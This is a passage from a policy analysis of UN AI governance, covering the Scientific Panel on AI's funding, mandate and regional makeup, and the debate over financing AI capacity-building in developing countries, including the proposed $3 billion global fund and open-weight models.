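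Funding raises a similar problem. The Assembly invited voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, on condition that they be made public. According to Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report*, the Panel named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors but gave no amounts. That September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. This doesn't prove that a donor changed a finding, but it suggests that the coalition was right to treat funding as a separate risk, since a ban on industry members would not have addressed it. Secure funding from the UN's regular budget would reduce the risk, but the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel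 "within existing resources".

### Advice, standards and regulation

The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The coalition had wanted the panel to make policy recommendations and contribute to standards.

Such a panel's independence would depend on which part of a standard it helps to write. The Scientific Panel reported, for example, that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Its members could help design a test for this in, say, Amharic or Quechua without giving up any independence. But a standard may also need a limit on how many unsafe answers are acceptable, and setting one requires a judgement about costs and risks. Companies would gain or lose from the limit and would lobby the members who set it. A year later, the same members might have to assess whether the limit had worked, and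 they would have an interest in finding that it had.

The Advisory Body avoided most of this difficulty by proposing a separate standards exchange, in which people from the panel would be one group among several. Governments kept the Panel out of standard-setting but have not created the exchange, through which the Panel's evidence was supposed to reach the people who write standards.

The Panel also applies the ban on prescription loosely. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel rules out any role in setting rules, enforcing standards or prescribing policy. Yet in its preliminary report, the Panel wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that rules on liability must take account of who controls an AI agent. These are effectively recommendations, though they don't include a draft law or a deadline.

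The coalition was more worried that governments would use the Panel and the Global Dialogue to delay or water down legislation. Because the Panel reports every year, a minister who wants to delay can always choose to wait for the next report. The Panel gave this concern some support when it described an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act on a risk by the time there is evidence of it.

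Still, a stronger mandate might have left the coalition with no panel. The United States objected even to this non-prescriptive version. Its complaint about regulation would have been much more accurate of the coalition's plan, which was meant to lead to enforceable rules.

The exclusion of military AI was another concession made to reach agreement. This limit is awkward because the same system can often serve both civilian and military purposes. For instance, the Panel may assess how criminals use AI agents to break into a hospital's computers, but not how an army might use such agents.

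### Size, regions and selection

The Panel has 40 members, which is within the coalition's limit of 50. The Assembly required a co-chair from a developing country, as the coalition wanted, and Ressa shares the post with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The Panel meets the coalition's wishes less clearly on regional balance. The table compares the members' nationalities with an equal split of the 40 seats among regional groups and with a split according to the number of countries in each group.

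| UN regional group | Countries | Members | Equal split | Split by number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 29 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The Western group has almost twice its equal share of seats. But the coalition's rule would have given Africa ten seats out of 50, the same one-fifth share it already has. Latin America and especially Eastern Europe would have gained, while Asia's share would have fallen. If the aim was to give the Global South more weight, allocating seats by number of countries would have worked better.

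The first full draft of the panel's terms, which ICC reproduced in its response, provided for 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and a 40-member advisory committee whose seats would be divided equally among the regions. Governments later merged the two into one panel and asked only for "balanced geographic representation". Global Partners Digital and ECNL had proposed a larger body of 50 to 100 members, according to CADE's *GPD and ECNL call for rights-based design*.

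There was no nomination committee either. The Secretary-General held an open call in the autumn of 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. He then put forward a single list of 19 women and 21 men. After the UN draft of July 2025, governments added to the final text a limit of two members per nationality and an instruction to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states. Council on Foreign Relations fellow Oweke recalls that developing countries had pressed for more government involvement in nominations, while rich countries strongly resisted any channel for government influence. Giving governments more say could make them more likely to accept the Panel's findings, but it also lets them reward loyal experts.

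Even a perfect regional quota would select members by nationality rather than experience. Of the eight African members, four hold professorships in Europe or North America, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. They may know conditions at home very well, but a panel that needs to know how AI works in a clinic with unreliable electricity should also consider where its members do their research.

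## Capacity-building: access to AI or the means to build it

The Scientific Panel can report that a country lacks data or computing power, but it has no money to change that. The Advisory Body proposed a capacity development network and a global fund for that purpose. Hardly anyone in the UN debate opposes "AI capacity" for developing countries, but participants disagree over whether it means using AI well, adapting it, or owning enough computers, data and expertise to build it.

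### What countries are supposed to gain

The UN AI Advisory Body took a middle position, arguing that every society needs people who understand what AI can and cannot do, but not every society needs computer scientists who build models. The network would offer training, data, computing time, fellowships and "sandboxes", which are controlled settings for trying out a system. The fund would pay for shared computers.

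The Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise computing power "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". It aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide", which means bringing every country up to a minimum and accepting that some will remain far ahead.

Governments relied more on private money. In the part of the Compact reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they called for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance capacity-building. Drafts of the Compact also promoted both the adaptation of existing models with local data and the use of blended finance, in which public or charitable money takes on some of the risk to attract private investors.

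There is a good case for this approach. Companies already own the chips, employ the engineers and have more to invest than aid agencies do. An agriculture ministry may have a working tool within months if it adapts an existing model to recognise local crop diseases, but it will wait years if it starts by building a data centre.

IT for Change put more weight on who controls the technology. In its August 2024 reply to the AI Opportunity Scan, it gave examples of how AI could speed up development, and described what prevents many countries from benefiting. It wanted aid budgets and international and regional financial institutions to fund AI research in developing countries. It also asked for binding rules on data that respect national sovereignty, and for reform of intellectual property law.

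During the negotiations on the Compact, Bot Populi criticised a draft for reducing AI capacity to importing and customising foreign models. The foreign supplier would then decide which languages to support and when to raise the price. The Scientific Panel later raised a related concern in its July report, that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026).

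### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The 1992 UN climate convention obliges all countries to protect the climate but calls on rich ones to lead, because they caused most of the problem and can best afford to act. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries had binding targets for cutting emissions.

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition to which IT for Change belongs, wants the same principle of common but differentiated responsibilities applied to AI. Its submission of 7 May, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), calls the principle a "ground norm" and justifies it by the lasting harm that extractivism has done to the South. In July, the Forum and the Global South Alliance asked for global commitments to "underwrite" AI infrastructure and models led by people in the South, arguing that trade, tax and intellectual property rules had moved wealth from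 South to North. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, published their statement in full.

The coalition specified only one duty, public finance. IT for Change's own texts suggest two others. Rich countries would relax intellectual property rules that stop others from inspecting or building on AI, and large companies would owe more than small ones for the data they use, as in the benefit-sharing rules Gurumurthy and Ashraf proposed. Developing countries would have duties too, since the responsibilities are common. The coalition wanted a precautionary approach to AI and protection of human rights everywhere.

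The analogy with climate change works best for the ability to pay. The Advisory Body itself compared AI with climate change, where the costs fall unevenly and poor countries need help to join the common effort. But it did not claim that rich countries owe this help as compensation.

Responsibility for harm is harder to transfer from climate policy to AI. Climate negotiators can count a country's emissions in tonnes, and a tonne warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted. There is no such unit for underpaid data labelling in Nairobi or for a folk song that a company used as training data. AI also benefits the countries whose labour and data it uses, and anyone calculating what those countries are owed would have to decide how much to subtract for the benefits. The climate convention also assigns duties to states, but a few companies control most of advanced AI.

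China is another difficulty. It counts as a developing country under the climate convention, but the coalition named Chinese corporations alongside American ones as dominating AI. The Advisory Body wrote that no developing country hosts any of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models, which can be true only if China is not a developing country. (The ranking is a rough guide anyway, because most of those clusters lack the graphics processing units, or GPUs, that advanced AI needs.)

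A fixed list of rich and poor countries caused trouble in climate politics too. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, partly because China and India had no targets. For AI, it would make more sense to set a company's duties by its computing power or AI revenue, wherever it is based. Ability to pay is enough to justify public finance, without settling who did the most harm.

### Where the money would come from

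After governments adopted the Compact, Bot Populi called for treating the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income as a minimum and for earmarking some of that aid for digital infrastructure outside the market. It also cited activists who regard unpaid aid as a debt to the Global South.

In 2023, the main donor countries gave about $223 billion in aid, or 0.37 per cent of their national income, by the OECD's count. At 0.7 per cent they would have given about $422 billion, so the shortfall was roughly $200 billion. In 2024, by the OECD's preliminary figures, aid fell to about $212 billion, or 0.33 per cent, and the shortfall grew to nearly $240 billion.

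Secretary-General Guterres wants $3 billion for the global fund, which he described as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026). The 2024 shortfall was almost 80 times the amount he wants. The same sum would pay for nearly 800 machines like Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that cost the British government £225 million, or about $300 million.

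By these figures, AI capacity is cheap compared with what donors have promised. That does not make the money more likely to arrive, since most donors have missed the target for half a century. If countries spent the $3 billion on large computers, it would buy only ten machines like Isambard, with nothing left for electricity or staff. Divided equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, it would come to about $33 million each.

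Bot Populi proposed two taxes as further sources of funding. Guterres originally suggested the digital development tax, a compulsory contribution from international platform companies, to pay for internet connections. Civil society groups have long promoted a global financial transactions tax, a small charge on trades in assets such as shares and currencies. Either could provide money that does not depend on each year's aid budget. But governments would have to legislate, and those that host the largest platforms or financial markets have the most reason to refuse. Platforms could also pass some of the cost on to customers, including those in the South.

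Guterres offered governments a voluntary version in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). A group of technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require transactions worth $6 trillion at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one.

He cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health organisation Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. Passengers in countries such as France must pay it, so the precedent supports a tax, which IT for Change prefers, more than it supports donations.

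The same report also weakens the case for relying on private investors. Guterres sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". In the lowest two, he found, returns are often too low to attract enough private investment, and blended finance for local AI companies will probably work only after a country has some minimum capacity. He wanted the fund to start there, with $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries out of the lowest tier within two to four years.

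Large announcements have not solved the problem. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, but Guterres noted that several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Even if the fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still receive nothing from recent initiatives.

IT for Change's allies have proposed a publicly funded "CERN for AI". In 2024, Bot Populi described an international research institution that would have its own computers and develop large models for public use. By 2026, the coalition wanted a network of research centres with a central hub, open to researchers and innovators from developing countries. This is closer to the Advisory Body's network, which the coalition also supports, but it would have permanent public funding and its own computers.

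The comparison with CERN is useful mainly because of how CERN raises money. Its member states pay according to their national income, so a scientist's access does not depend on a company's goodwill. But most of CERN's members are European countries paying for a laboratory their own scientists use, whereas a CERN for AI would need rich countries to pay for a facility mainly for other countries' use.

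### How good is the evidence?

Bot Populi supported its argument against markets with figures from the mobile operators' association, GSMA. In 2023, 5 per cent of the world's people had no mobile broadband coverage, but another 38 per cent had coverage and did not use it. In more than half the countries of Sub-Saharan Africa, a gigabyte of data still cost at least 2 per cent of average monthly income.

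This is good evidence that access does not guarantee use, but it doesn't help much in deciding who should build the infrastructure. Private operators built much of the network that reaches 95 per cent of people. A government could help more people use it by subsidising phones or data, without owning any masts. A public data centre could also stand idle if nobody nearby had the skills or money to use it.

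Bot Populi added that the number of Africans who had coverage but did not use it rose between 2014 and 2020. This number can rise even as more people get online. If coverage grows from 50 to 80 people in every 100 and use doubles from 20 to 40, the number with coverage who do not use it rises from 30 to 40.

Its second example was a translation model that Meta released in 2022 for 200 languages, 54 of them African. The model had quality problems in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, and the local groups Lesan and Ghana NLP did better in those languages. According to Bot Populi, Meta's announcement still drove investment away from local businesses. If so, a free product did harm by making investors think the problem was solved. Meta let others download and adapt the model, but not for commercial use, so a local company could not build a business on it.

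The example is now old, and large companies have since done more. Google added 110 languages to its translation service in 2024, about a quarter of them African. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. Such partnerships weaken the claim that foreign companies will neglect small markets. But this one needed a government with money and its own priorities, so a poorer country may find it hard to copy.

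The coalition's claim that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity is plausible, but the July statement gives no source. It also leaves unclear whether "capacity" means chips, electricity or buildings, and whether a centre that an American company runs in India counts as American.

A similar number that circulated at the same time measures website visits. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cited an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the major platforms' websites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6 per cent. Those figures suggest that use is even more concentrated, but they cannot confirm a claim about data centres.

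### The Scientific Panel's brief

In November 2026, the Scientific Panel published a brief on capacity-building that criticized both racing to build the largest models and relying on access. The panel wrote that countries can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, and should choose according to the problem and their resources. The table draws on UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, and Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

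| The Panel's finding | Which side it helps |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, the most advanced ones, are not the only route | Both: the Compact promotes adaptation, and IT for Change's coalition favours "frugal" AI |
| Access alone does not ensure that a country benefits | IT for Change |
| Countries can adapt language models at modest cost with rented computing power | The Compact's approach |
| Data can be reused most widely but attracts the least investment | IT for Change, on the need for funding; it does not settle who should own the data |
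| AI works much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can bypass its safeguards more easily in some of them | IT for Change, because local speakers have to test it |
| Systems for specific tasks have brought documented benefits in health and agriculture | Mainly the Compact's approach, since a country need not build a general model |

The Panel and the coalition still disagree about how much independence open models provide. The Panel wrote that adapting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can enable "sovereign AI". The coalition had already said in its July statement that even open models often depend on proprietary infrastructure.

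Both are partly right. Suppose a health ministry runs an open-weight model on servers rented from a foreign company. If the company doubles its price, the ministry can move the model elsewhere, which it could not do with a closed model. But it still needs access to chips, and it depends on the original developer for the next version unless it can train one itself.

The brief also gives reason to spend money on institutions as well as machines. Boechat cites figures from the OECD showing that 83 per cent of its member countries have bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment. If many rich countries skip this step, a poorer country that buys computers before hiring people to check the systems is likely to skip it too.

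### Health, ageing chips and open models

Aid for AI competes with aid for health. The United States, long the largest donor, closed its aid agency in 2025, and a minister with too few HIV drugs has good reason to put data centres second. Bot Populi argued that donors should give more in total. Earmarking money for AI does not achieve that by itself, and in a shrinking budget it takes money from something else. Guterres argued that cutting AI investment would be short-sighted because AI will affect every sector. That is a reason to spend something on AI, but not to fund it before medicines. The fund that fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria has disbursed over $65 billion since 2002, so in an average year it spends about as much as the whole AI fund would cost. New taxes are the most useful part of Bot Populi's plan because they would avoid much of this competition, but they are also the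 hardest part to obtain.

Computers also age quickly. If a $300 million machine is useful for five years, its owner has to save $60 million a year to replace it, on top of paying for power. If a donor pays only to set up the machine, the country has to pay for power and replacement. Older chips can still be used to adapt small models, and the building, power supply and trained staff last longer than the chips do. A shared regional centre with a guaranteed replacement budget is therefore easier to justify than a separate centre in every country. Renting makes more sense where demand is uncertain.

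Cheap access and open-weight models may help more people sooner. The Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026) notes that closed models lead on the most demanding tests, but open ones can be cheaper, faster and easier to customise. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan argues that open models turn a rented service into shared infrastructure. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops such models, so the company has a commercial interest in the argument.

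This objection is convincing on timing for most of the poorest countries, which can adapt models now but could not train a leading one this decade with any sum under discussion. Even with open models, though, they would still need public money to collect data, pay native speakers to test the results and train staff. IT for Change's case is most convincing on these needs. The weakest part is its implication that a country must own its computers before it can benefit.

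### The fund and the network by late 2026

The Compact's commitment on financing was easy to fulfil because the UN set only one milestone, a report on voluntary options, and marked it complete once Guterres submitted his in July 2025. He set the $3 billion target at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In July he was still promising recommendations for the fund soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund appears to have remained a proposal late in the year.

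The capacity network made more progress. Fourteen countries had nominated institutions by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Fudan University, a member of the network, reports in *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) that it opened in Geneva on 5 July with members from 19 countries and organisations. Centres in China, India and Senegal led the preparations, and the Chinese centre, at Fudan, took the lead on a temporary secretariat and on drafting the rules.

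Institutions from Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, Kenya and Vietnam were among those that signed the cooperation framework. The members planned a common curriculum and wider use of open computing and data, which matches much of what the Advisory Body proposed. But without the fund that was supposed to channel money through the network, members' offerings depend on contributions from their own governments and universities. That gives an advantage to countries that can afford to contribute more, including China.

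On 23 November, participants at a UN-backed summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. They also called for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported no sum for either and no pledge to the global fund.
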